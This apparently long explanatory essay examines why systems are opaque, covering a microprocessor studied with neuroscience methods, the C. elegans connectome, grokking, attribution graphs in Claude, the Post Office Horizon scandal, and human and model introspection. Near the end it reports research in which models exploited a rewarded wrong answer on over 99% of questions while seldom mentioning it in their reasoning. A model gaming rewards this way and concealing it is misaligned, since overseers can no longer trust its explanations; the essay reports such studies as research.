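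Leaving something out of the statement causes similar problems. kirancodes.me describes a bug in lean-zip, a program for ZIP files that comes with Lean proofs. The program did not check the file size stated in a ZIP file, so a false size could stop it from working. The proofs did not rule this out because nobody had specified how the program should handle such a file.

People can make exact statements about neural networks. For example, a unit with the weights 0.5 and −0.25 never outputs more than 2 if both of its inputs are between 0 and 4. The largest output comes from inputs of 4 and 0, which proves the limit for infinitely many possible inputs without testing each one. A regulator could also use a computer to check that an applicant's sex never changes the result of the tree with 20 questions. If sex is one of the questions, the computer has to compare 524,288 pairs of endings, which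 takes less than a second.

Nobody has yet given a comparably exact statement of "this model is honest". Defining an honest model as one that writes only true sentences would be too strict, because honest people make mistakes and a model that writes a story on request is not lying. A model could meet an easily checked definition, such as never producing the words "I am lying", and still deceive people constantly. A definition closer to the ordinary meaning is that an honest model never asserts what it believes to be false. To check that, a computer would need an exact rule for which activations count as a belief, and nobody knows how to write one.

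## Opacity caused by missing theory

Researchers lack the theory needed to write a rule for which activations count as a belief. Someone who can see the whole system, has permission to change any part of it and has plenty of time can still be unable to say what the parts are for.

### A microchip studied as if it were a brain

Many neuroscientists believe that they mainly need more data to understand the brain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this belief on the MOS 6502, a processor chip that engineers already understand. The Apple I and Commodore 64 computers used this chip, and an Atari games console used a nearly identical one. A team called Visual6502 had photographed the chip's silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or tiny switches, connect. The team's simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage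 on every wire, and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second.

Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip. They treated each game as a type of behaviour and applied standard methods from neuroscience. One of these is to damage part of a brain and see what goes wrong. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game could still draw its first picture. Disabling a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases, stopped all three games in 1,560, stopped two games in 200 and stopped just one in 186. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

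The chip's transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some are Donkey Kong transistors and others are Space Invaders transistors. Suppose that Donkey Kong has to add 3 and 1 as it starts up, while Space Invaders only has to add 2 and 1. In binary, the chip's number system, these sums are 11 + 1 and 10 + 1. Only the first requires a carry, as 9 + 1 does in ordinary arithmetic. A fault in the carrying circuit would therefore stop Donkey Kong and leave Space Invaders running, even though the circuit isn't specific to either game.

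The other methods misled in different ways.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors seem strongly tuned to brightness | The five examples have no direct connection with it |
| Compare pairs of transistors | Very weak correlations, as if each acted alone | The transistors work together closely |
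| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity predicts another's | In Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator on the registers, two kinds of temporary store | The accumulator does influence the registers |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns match the chip's clock and its memory signal | The match is real but explains little about how the chip processes information |

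Better recordings would not have prevented these mistakes, because the recordings were already complete. An electrical engineering student would instead explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, perhaps by adding two numbers, and stores the result. The adder is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

Jonas and Kording thought better theories were the most obvious thing that could have helped, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. They also wanted experiments that isolate a single computation. Their own tests covered only the first seconds of three games, and a program that did nothing but add would have made the effects of damaging the chip much easier to interpret. But a researcher has to suspect that the chip adds before thinking of running such a program.

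Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from processors. Neurons come in hundreds of types and behave partly at random, while the chip's transistors are all alike and completely predictable. Most of these differences make the chip easier to study, so the results on the chip are a good reason to distrust the same methods when researchers use them alone on brains. The comparison is less fair to methods that rely on specialised regions, because a brain's regions may be more specialised than the chip's.

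### The worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a biological case similar to the chip. It has 302 neurons, and in 1986 biologists published a nearly complete map of the connections between them. Yet by 2025, when an essay in the magazine Asterisk described more than 25 years of attempts, nobody had built a simulation that behaves like a real worm. David Dalrymple, who was working on one of those attempts in 2011, said that year that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020.

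The Asterisk essay argues that this failure is due mostly to missing data. It would be a clear case of missing theory if the 1986 map contained everything relevant about the worm's nervous system. But the map shows which neurons connect, not how strong the connections are, how much stimulation makes each neuron respond, or how these properties change as the worm learns. Biologists made it from electron microscope images of sliced, dead tissue, which can't show these properties. For decades, the only way to measure a living neuron's electrical properties was to place an electrode on it by hand, which is feasible for about three neurons at once.

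The map also leaves out the sign of each connection, which is whether it makes the receiving neuron more or less active. With 20 connections of unknown sign, over a million different circuits would share the same wiring diagram. The chip's diagram was enough for an accurate simulation only because engineers know exactly what a transistor does.

The worm's neurons also signal outside the wiring by releasing molecules called neuropeptides, which can affect other neurons at a distance. A 2023 map of this "wireless" network showed that neurons have more neuropeptide links than wired ones on average, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* notes that no simulation accounts for neuropeptides, and that existing models predict only seconds ahead.

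Andrew Leifer's team at Princeton University collected some of the missing data by stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time and recording how the others responded. They averaged results from 113 worms and covered about two-thirds of the possible pairs of head neurons. The team's *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* compares three ways of predicting which neurons are active together without stimulation. Counting the connections between neurons worked poorly. A model that used the whole wiring diagram did better, but still fairly badly, and the measured responses did best.

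Leifer's team later trained a computer model on some of these measurements, allowing signals to travel only along the worm's real connections. The model reproduced most of the remaining responses, including those between neurons with no direct connection. It did badly with scrambled wiring. This is good evidence that the wiring matters and that the earlier models lacked data about how the connections behave. But Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told The Transmitter that only the model knows where the causality comes from. The team could predict many of the responses but could not say which pathways produced them.

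The data are still incomplete. *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (October 2026) uses a model of 188 neurons in the worm's head. The model relies on measurements of 23,264 of the 35,156 possible neuron pairs and on predicted signs for the connections.

Wiring alone is sometimes enough to answer a narrower question. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* describes a model of the fruit fly's brain that needs no training. When researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted activity in the neurons that extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. But the model is very simplified and can't reproduce everything a fly does.

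The dispute over the worm is partly about whether the goal is to simulate its movement or to explain it. Making a simulated worm wriggle like a real one mainly requires measurements, but explaining why it wriggles may also require a theory, because researchers could build a perfect copy of the worm and understand it no better than the original. The worm is currently a poor example of missing theory alone, since so much of the relevant data is missing too.

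### A network that adds on a clock with 113 hours

A small neural network provides a much cleaner example, because only the theory changed. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that does addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around at 113 as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. For example, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113.

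The network can receive 12,769 (113 × 113) different questions, and the researchers trained it on 30% of them. It soon memorised those answers but still failed on the other questions. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of those right too. Researchers call such delayed improvement "grokking".

The researchers had access to every weight throughout. The network's published dimensions imply roughly 226,000 weights, which a person could read in under three days at one per second. The researchers also knew that the network performed addition, but they did not know how.

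Nanda found the answer with a Fourier transform, a standard mathematical tool that breaks a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. The network's internal representation of the numbers 0 to 112 could have contained 56 frequencies, but only six were significant, and the later parts of the network mainly used five. Waves are closely related to circles, since the height of a point moving steadily round a circle traces out a wave. The network was turning addition into rotation, in four steps:

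1. It converts each input into an angle. The number *a* becomes *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number. Each increase of 1 in *a* therefore adds *k*/113 of a full turn. The network stores the cosine and sine of the angle.
2. It combines the two angles, using the rule cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and a similar rule for sines.
3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which amounts to turning back by *c* and checking how close this comes to the starting point.
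4. It repeats this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds the scores and chooses the answer with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of full turns. Here the number of turns is *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113. Since 113 is prime and *k* is between 1 and 112, this is a whole number only when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, that is, when *c* equals *a* + *b* modulo 113. For 100 + 50 and the answer 37, *a* + *b* − *c* is 113, so the angle is *k* full turns and the score is 1.

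Using five frequencies helps because a single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. When *k* is 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer, 37. If all five frequencies counted equally, 37 would score 5 in total and 45 only about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing everything else from its outputs cut its error by 70%. They also replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with simple formulas based on the theory, without affecting its accuracy.

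The theory also explained the sudden improvement. The network built its rotation mechanism gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, but its answers to new questions hardly improved during that time. They improved later, as training removed what the network had memorised. Someone who saw only the answers would have missed most of this process.

Explaining one network does not necessarily explain others that do the same job. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms for the same sums.

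Choosing the wrong mathematical tool can also make a simple mechanism look complicated. Researchers who applied the usual Fourier transform to networks that multiply on a clock found every frequency present, which suggested that these networks used a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the tool caused this result. On a clock with seven hours, numbers that differ by a multiple of 7 are the same, so 3² (9) is 2 and 3³ (27) is 6. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5 on this clock, the same as 12. A Fourier transform designed for multiplication showed that the networks turn multiplication into addition in this way, and it described their apparently chaotic activity with only a few frequencies.

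### How a language model finds the capital of Texas

Working out the addition network took a lot of manual effort, and Nanda and colleagues warned that larger models would need automated methods. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied one such method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The method produces an "attribution graph", a diagram of some of the steps between a particular prompt and the model's response.

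Many neurons in a language model seem to have several unrelated functions, which makes them hard to label. The researchers therefore trained a "replacement model" to imitate much of Claude's internal calculation using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and researchers can often label one by looking at the texts that activate it. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features influenced each other and the response. They then removed the least important features and grouped the rest by meaning.

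One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude correctly completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin or worked out the state first. The graph showed both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin", and a direct path also led from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", California's capital. This is strong evidence that the Texas features influenced the original answer. The change would be hard to explain if Claude had relied only on a memorised link between the two cities.

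The method can also reveal steps that aren't evident from the response. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made Claude write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

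Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model copies Claude imperfectly, and the researchers had to account for the differences with "error nodes" that they couldn't interpret. The method also takes as given Claude's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words, so the graphs don't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

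In May 2025 Anthropic released tools for making attribution graphs of models with public weights (*open source circuit tracing*, 2025). Outsiders who already had white-box access to those models could then use the same method to interpret them.

### Did researchers misread the neurons?

The need for a replacement model rests on superposition, the theory that a network without enough neurons for every concept represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. One neuron in an early image-recognition model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed to be an example.

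Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who helped develop this view, now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons in modern language models are understandable without a replacement model. His new explanation of the cat and car neuron is that it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

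Cammarata argues that a neuron's responses often make sense to someone who has watched it develop. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might well think it detected two unrelated things.

In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. (A neuron has two poles because its activation can be positive or negative.) About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model were interpretable. The 90% and 1.7% figures are not directly comparable because the models, tools and standards differ. Cammarata says the new percentages depend on what counts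 as one job, and calls the essay reporting them a working hypothesis.

Other researchers are sceptical. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal workings. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda also disputes Cammarata's claim. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the subject. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the company discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with OpenAI, whose chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

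Hilton and Cammarata could both be largely right, because a researcher might know what every neuron involved in an answer responds to and still not know how the neurons combined to produce it.

There is some practical evidence that the labels are useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose individual neurons by what activated them and what they contributed to a model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than programs trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

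### Narrower aims for interpretability research

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and activations. Two of the field's leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a change from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Smith, Nanda and six others.

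Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now prioritizes work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so investigators learn less from reading their output.

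Answering questions of this kind takes less theory than explaining the whole model. To find out whether a model represented the concept of Texas, an investigator needs a reliable way to recognise that concept in its activations, but not an account of everything else the model was doing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. In their tests, the new version more reliably found the intermediate concepts the model used in its reasoning.

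Researchers do not yet agree on some basic questions, such as where one mechanism in a network ends and another begins. The blogger CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that the field needs "a clearer ontology of computation in neural networks", meaning a better account of the basic units. Lindsey and colleagues admit that their own candidate, the feature, is still a fuzzy notion, whereas biologists had cells to look for once they had microscopes.

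### Is missing theory just complexity?

A sceptic could argue that opacity caused by missing theory is only a form of opacity caused by complexity. A theory is a short description of something that would otherwise take too long to follow, so a being with unlimited time and memory would never need one. Søgaard's hypothesis that there are no small inference-opaque models would support this view.

The addition network is strong evidence against it. Recording every activation for all 12,769 questions would only have given a team a longer list of numbers. The network had just as many weights after Nanda explained it as before. People could also describe its behaviour very briefly from the start, by saying that it adds, without knowing how it did so.

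The sceptic might reply that a patient team with unlimited time to think would eventually have tried a Fourier transform. It probably would have, but by that standard almost every unsolved scientific problem would be a case of complexity. The standard would also ignore the practical difference that extra people make. Doubling their number roughly halves the time needed to read a list of weights, but it would not have helped a team understand the multiplication network while they were applying the wrong transform.

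A system can also be too complex to follow even when the theory is complete. An engineer who understands every circuit in the 6502 could not follow the 1.5 gigabytes of data from one second of Donkey Kong. The engineer would know what any transistor was doing, but might need a computer's help to find out why a pixel was the wrong colour.

The sceptic has a better case with large models, where nobody knows how much of the difficulty a better theory would remove. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses. Some of this complexity may be an artefact of their tools, as it was with the multiplication network, but some may be real.

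*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a study of 23 open models, suggests that good labels for neurons would not be enough to make a model understandable. The study measured how many neurons a model must keep active for each word or piece of a word to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if researchers could label every neuron correctly, they would have far more of them to follow in the larger model.

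## Weights, brains and institutions compared

When critics call neural networks black boxes, defenders often reply that human brains, companies and government departments are black boxes too. All of these can be opaque, but for different reasons. The table is written for an inquirer who has the relevant expertise and wants to know why the system produced a particular result.

| Cause | Weights of a neural network | A living brain | An institution |
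|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | High if a company keeps the weights private, none once it publishes them | Low, because nobody holds a record of the neurons' activity, though the person can lie about their reasons | Often high, because members can withhold files and have reputations to protect |
| Lack of access | Low for anyone with the file, who can read, change, copy and rerun everything | High, because instruments miss nearly every neuron and nobody can copy or reset a brain | Medium, because investigators can read records and question members, but can't recover what nobody wrote down or remembers |
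| Complexity | High, because billions of weights interact | High, because about 86 billion neurons interact | High, because many people share the work and each sees only a part |
| Missing theory | High, because researchers know what only some of the parts represent | High for neurons, much lower for everyday behaviour | Low for single steps, which people can describe in ordinary language, but higher for the behaviour of the whole |

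### Predicting a brain without inspecting it

Neural networks are the easiest of the three to inspect, yet people are much better at predicting each other than at predicting networks. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave an example in *Psychosemantics* (1987). A stranger phones from Arizona and asks Fodor to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor agrees and says his flight will arrive at three. The stranger knows almost nothing else about Fodor and nothing about his neurons, but can predict where he will be at three on Tuesday.

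The stranger is using a theory that nearly everyone learns in childhood, which explains what people do by what they believe and want. The theory doesn't make the neurons any less opaque, but people can use it to answer most of the questions they ask about each other.

The theory can fail badly in unfamiliar situations. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Psychiatrists predicted that about one person in a thousand would continue to the highest voltage, but 26 out of 40 did in the first published version of the experiment.

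People naturally apply the same theory to chatbots, with less reason to trust it. If a colleague can write a working program, it is safe to assume that they know 9.9 is bigger than 9.11. That assumption was wrong about the version of Llama that Transluce studied. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so its answers often resemble a person's, but it may make mistakes that a person wouldn't.

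### How an institution becomes opaque to its own members

An institution can be opaque even though its members can say what they did and why, because each of them may know only their own part. The economist Adam Smith observed in 1776 that even a labourer's ordinary possessions depend on the work of a vast number of people. The philosopher Eric Schliesser, on his blog digressionsimpressions, treats this as an early description of epistemic opacity. No one who helps make a woollen coat, from the shepherd to the tailor, can survey the whole process.

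Dividing up the work doesn't always have this effect. During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony organised a large group of people to calculate mathematical tables for the new decimal system. Each person carried out simple steps and didn't need to understand the rest, but a skilled mathematician could in principle check the whole process. The difference is that Prony's project, unlike an economy, was designed from start to finish.

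Schliesser extended the idea to governments in two essays on the blog Crooked Timber. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) begins with Jean-Jacques Rousseau's 1755 discussion of how governing a nation differs from managing an estate. A ruler cannot watch a whole population and so appoints officials, but the officials are hard to watch too.

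Suppose a king wants to know how much grain each village grows. He sends tax collectors, but cannot tell how much grain they keep. He then sends inspectors to check the collectors, but cannot tell which inspectors take bribes. Schliesser argues that much of modern government grew this way, through censuses, registers and audits that each made something visible but also created new processes that were hard to follow.

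Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, sees courts as partly auditors of other institutions, because they have the authority to settle disputed facts, such as which of two property deeds is valid. But courts are slow and expensive, and some of their own procedures are opaque. Schliesser expects large language models (LLMs) to intensify the whole pattern by replacing steps that people could follow with steps that they can't.

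The argument explains why a government can keep adding inspectors and still not see everything, but it doesn't show that opacity always grows. If the king's inspectors are mostly honest, he knows more about the grain than he did before, even if he knows little about the inspectors.

A reader, D. S. Battistoli, objected in a comment that bureaucracies differ from language models in an important way, because a ruler can send an auditor to find out afterwards why a bureaucracy made a decision, but no auditor can do this for a model. Schliesser liked the point but would not rule out future methods for auditing a model's internal steps. The essay makes a similar comparison with aircraft. Investigators can often work out why a plane crashed from its flight recorder, also called a black box, and Schliesser notes that language models have no equivalent.

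Battistoli is right that people can usually explain the steps of a bureaucratic decision, but a model's auditor can have a more complete record. A company that saves the input, the weights and any random choices can recompute the activations behind an answer years later, whereas a civil servant may have forgotten the case or have a reason to lie. However, the auditor often cannot interpret those activations. An institution's auditor may have clear testimony but incomplete records.

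### The Post Office Horizon scandal

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The technology company Fujitsu developed and ran it. Sub-postmasters, who run branches under contract, entered their sales into Horizon, which calculated how much cash they should have. If they had less, the Post Office made them pay the difference. It also prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

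Horizon had bugs that made money appear to be missing when it wasn't. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report (2025) concludes that courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that the Post Office wrongly held thousands responsible for losses that had never happened. About 10,000 people were eligible to claim compensation by June 2025.

The most detailed account of the system is Mr Justice Fraser's High Court judgment of December 2019 on a claim by more than 500 sub-postmasters. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026) includes the judgment among its published documents. Fraser's findings let us separate several causes of opacity.

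**What people hid.** Some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon's launch that it could produce false losses. Fujitsu kept internal fault logs, and in February 2006 an employee wrote in one that a problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal saw no sign that the Post Office had disclosed any of these logs to the 42 convicted people whose appeals it was hearing.

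In 2010, staff from both organisations considered a note on a bug affecting about 40 branches. Nobody had told the branches. The note warned that one way of correcting the accounts could show branches "that Horizon can lose data", and that wider knowledge of the bug could affect ongoing court cases.

Fujitsu employees could add transactions to a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and these would look as though the sub-postmaster had made them. Fraser found that Fujitsu might not have fully disclosed this ability even to the Post Office, and that the Post Office had made misleading public statements as a result.

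The accused sub-postmasters could look at their own transactions for only 42 days, later extended to 60. They could print them on till rolls, but a Post Office witness used the size of the courtroom to show how long the roll for one busy day would be. They couldn't see what happened to the data after it left the branch. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, which its chief architect said was deliberate.

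Fujitsu held a record of every key pressed in a branch. The Post Office had a contractual right to this record but usually used less reliable summaries. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request above an annual allowance, and some Post Office documents suggest that the cost discouraged requests. A sub-postmaster in Lepton disputed a shortfall of about £80 and hired a forensic accountant. When a Fujitsu engineer checked the full record, it contradicted the summary.

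The law made the lack of access more damaging. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts in England and Wales presume a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Fujitsu held the evidence that the sub-postmasters needed to challenge this presumption.

The Post Office and Fujitsu could have removed most of these barriers by cooperating, so secrecy caused much of the lack of access. But no one can now recover some of the facts. Fujitsu staff used one powerful support role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, about once per working day. Logs of such use began only in 2009, and until July 2015 they recorded when someone logged on and off but not what they did.

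No one person understood the whole of Horizon. Each sub-postmaster had seen only a small part of it. The Post Office depended on Fujitsu to tell it whether a bug had caused a shortfall. Its lawyers argued in court about whether sub-postmasters could dispute figures on the system, though the Post Office should have known the answer. Fujitsu had the fault logs but had never counted the bugs its investigations had found. The Post Office issued over 100,000 corrections to branch accounts every year but did not keep complete records of how many it later withdrew.

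Yet understanding the software required no new theory. Programmers had written Horizon to do bookkeeping, and experts who read enough of the logs could explain what had gone wrong. Fraser identified 25 bugs that could have affected branch accounts, and there was evidence that 22 had lasting effects on them.

### When an institution decides not to find out

Some of the Post Office's ignorance fits none of the four causes neatly. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, its head of product and branch accounting, considered whether to commission an independent review of Horizon. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court, and that if it seemed to doubt its own system, all its prosecutions would have to stop. The Post Office did not appoint independent reviewers until 2012.

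Something similar happened in July 2016, when the chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a point-by-point report on a blogger's claims about Horizon. A senior colleague ordered an urgent review. Later that day he wrote to the same people, "Can you stand down on this please?" The Post Office has blacked out parts of the emails, so they do not show why.

This is close to secrecy, except that people with the power to investigate avoided learning something they might have had to disclose. If asked whether anyone knew the answer, they could honestly say no. An investigator studying an institution should therefore also ask whether anyone chose not to look.

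### A reliable system and an unreliable accusation

Fraser also heard two experts who had studied Horizon differently. Jason Coyne, for the sub-postmasters, went through thousands of fault logs to see what had happened in particular cases. Robert Worden, for the Post Office, started from the system's overall reliability.

Worden calculated that a bug like one already known had about a 2 in 1,000,000 chance of affecting a given branch in a given month. A hundred such bugs would raise the chance to only 1 in 5,000, and reaching 1 in 10 would take 50,000 bugs. He argued that no commercial system could have that many serious bugs, and that Horizon was therefore very unlikely to have caused any particular loss.

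Fraser called this method "wholly flawed". It assumed that bugs affect branches at random and that the claimants were a random sample of sub-postmasters. One bug seems to have affected only branches with a particular arrangement, and another affected only foreign exchange. The claimants were people who had already found shortfalls they couldn't explain.

Evidence that a system usually works can be sound and still reveal little about the cases in which someone has a reason to complain. Suppose that Horizon had a hundred of Worden's bugs, which would cause 200 false shortfalls in every million monthly branch accounts, and that theft caused another 200 real ones. Bugs would leave 99.98% of the accounts correct, but half of the people with a shortfall would be innocent.

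The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions in *Hamilton*, as its later judgment in another group of cases confirms (Court of Appeal, 2021). It did so after the group litigation had forced disclosure of the fault logs.

### Do people know their own reasons?

The usual way round the opacity of a brain is to ask its owner. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson cast doubt on this method in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 shoppers which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers tended to prefer those further to the right:

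| Position | Share of shoppers who chose it |
|---|---|
| Far left | 12% |
| Second | 17% |
| Third | 31% |
| Far right | 40% |

When Nisbett and Wilson asked for reasons, none of the shoppers mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by applying a shared theory of what causes such behaviour. A shopper who says she chose a pair of stockings for its knit is making the same guess an onlooker would make. In other experiments, observers who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

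*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of faces and chose the face they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch in no more than about a quarter of these trials. In the rest, they generally gave reasons, and some praised features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

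Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people will be right about the reasons for their behaviour when the true cause is also the one that common sense suggests. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people are more reliable when they report their thoughts during a task than when they explain them afterwards. A chess player can usually say which moves they considered, even if they can't say why one move occurred to them first.

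Institutions have a different weakness, in that their official statements can conflict with existing records. In 2015 the Post Office told sub-postmasters that there was no evidence of computer faults causing money to go missing. Fraser found this statement wrong, and fault logs contradicting it already existed. He gave more weight to internal documents, which people had written without an outside audience in mind. An investigator can do that because an institution, unlike a brain, leaves written traces of its decisions as it makes them.

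### Do models know theirs?

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. Their attribution graph showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the answer at about 92. The other worked out the last digit, using features that responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The answer had to end in 5 and be close to 92, which left 95.

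When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Schoolbooks teach this method, but the researchers found no sign of it in the calculation. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from texts written by people, but learned to do arithmetic separately, through training. Claude's answer is therefore much like the shopper's remark about the knit, and doesn't imply that Claude was hiding anything.

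People also rely on models' explanations when the stakes are higher than in an addition problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how reliable those explanations are. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether the model's chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

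The same researchers trained models in artificial settings where choosing a certain wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to exploit this on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. These models are old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but testers can repeat the method on any model.

Models can sometimes report their reasons accurately. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o to make choices, for instance between flats, according to randomly chosen priorities. One version might strongly favour natural light and slightly disfavour high ceilings. Nobody told the models these priorities, and the models could not guess them from common sense because they were random. The models still described them with moderate accuracy, and more accurately after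 further training on examples of correct reports.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested self-knowledge more directly. Lindsey added a concept's activation pattern to a model while it was working and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. That is far too unreliable for an audit, but it shows more self-knowledge than the schoolbook answer about addition would suggest, since the model could not have found the concept by reading its own earlier text.

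In both studies, the researchers knew the right answer in advance because they had put it there. Psychologists can do this only in a limited way, by arranging stockings or swapping photographs. With white-box access, researchers can test a model's reports much more thoroughly than a person's, though the results so far are often poor.

### Is it unfair to ask more of algorithms?

If people's reasons are also unreliable, it may seem unfair to demand better ones from machines. The philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues made this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). It has four main premises:

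1. When people justify a decision, others accept an answer in terms of reasons, and do not ask for an account of their neurons.
2. The real causes of human decisions are often hidden, even from the people who make them.
3. Algorithms are little worse than people in this respect, and are sometimes better.
4. It is wrong to hold two similarly opaque decision-makers to different standards without a good reason.

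Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an algorithm's users should generally have to give the kind of reasons that people give, not an account of the algorithm's internal structure. They worry that some proposed rules set a standard that no human official could meet. If a regulator banned a lending model for failing this standard, applicants might end up with loan officers who were less accurate and no easier to understand.

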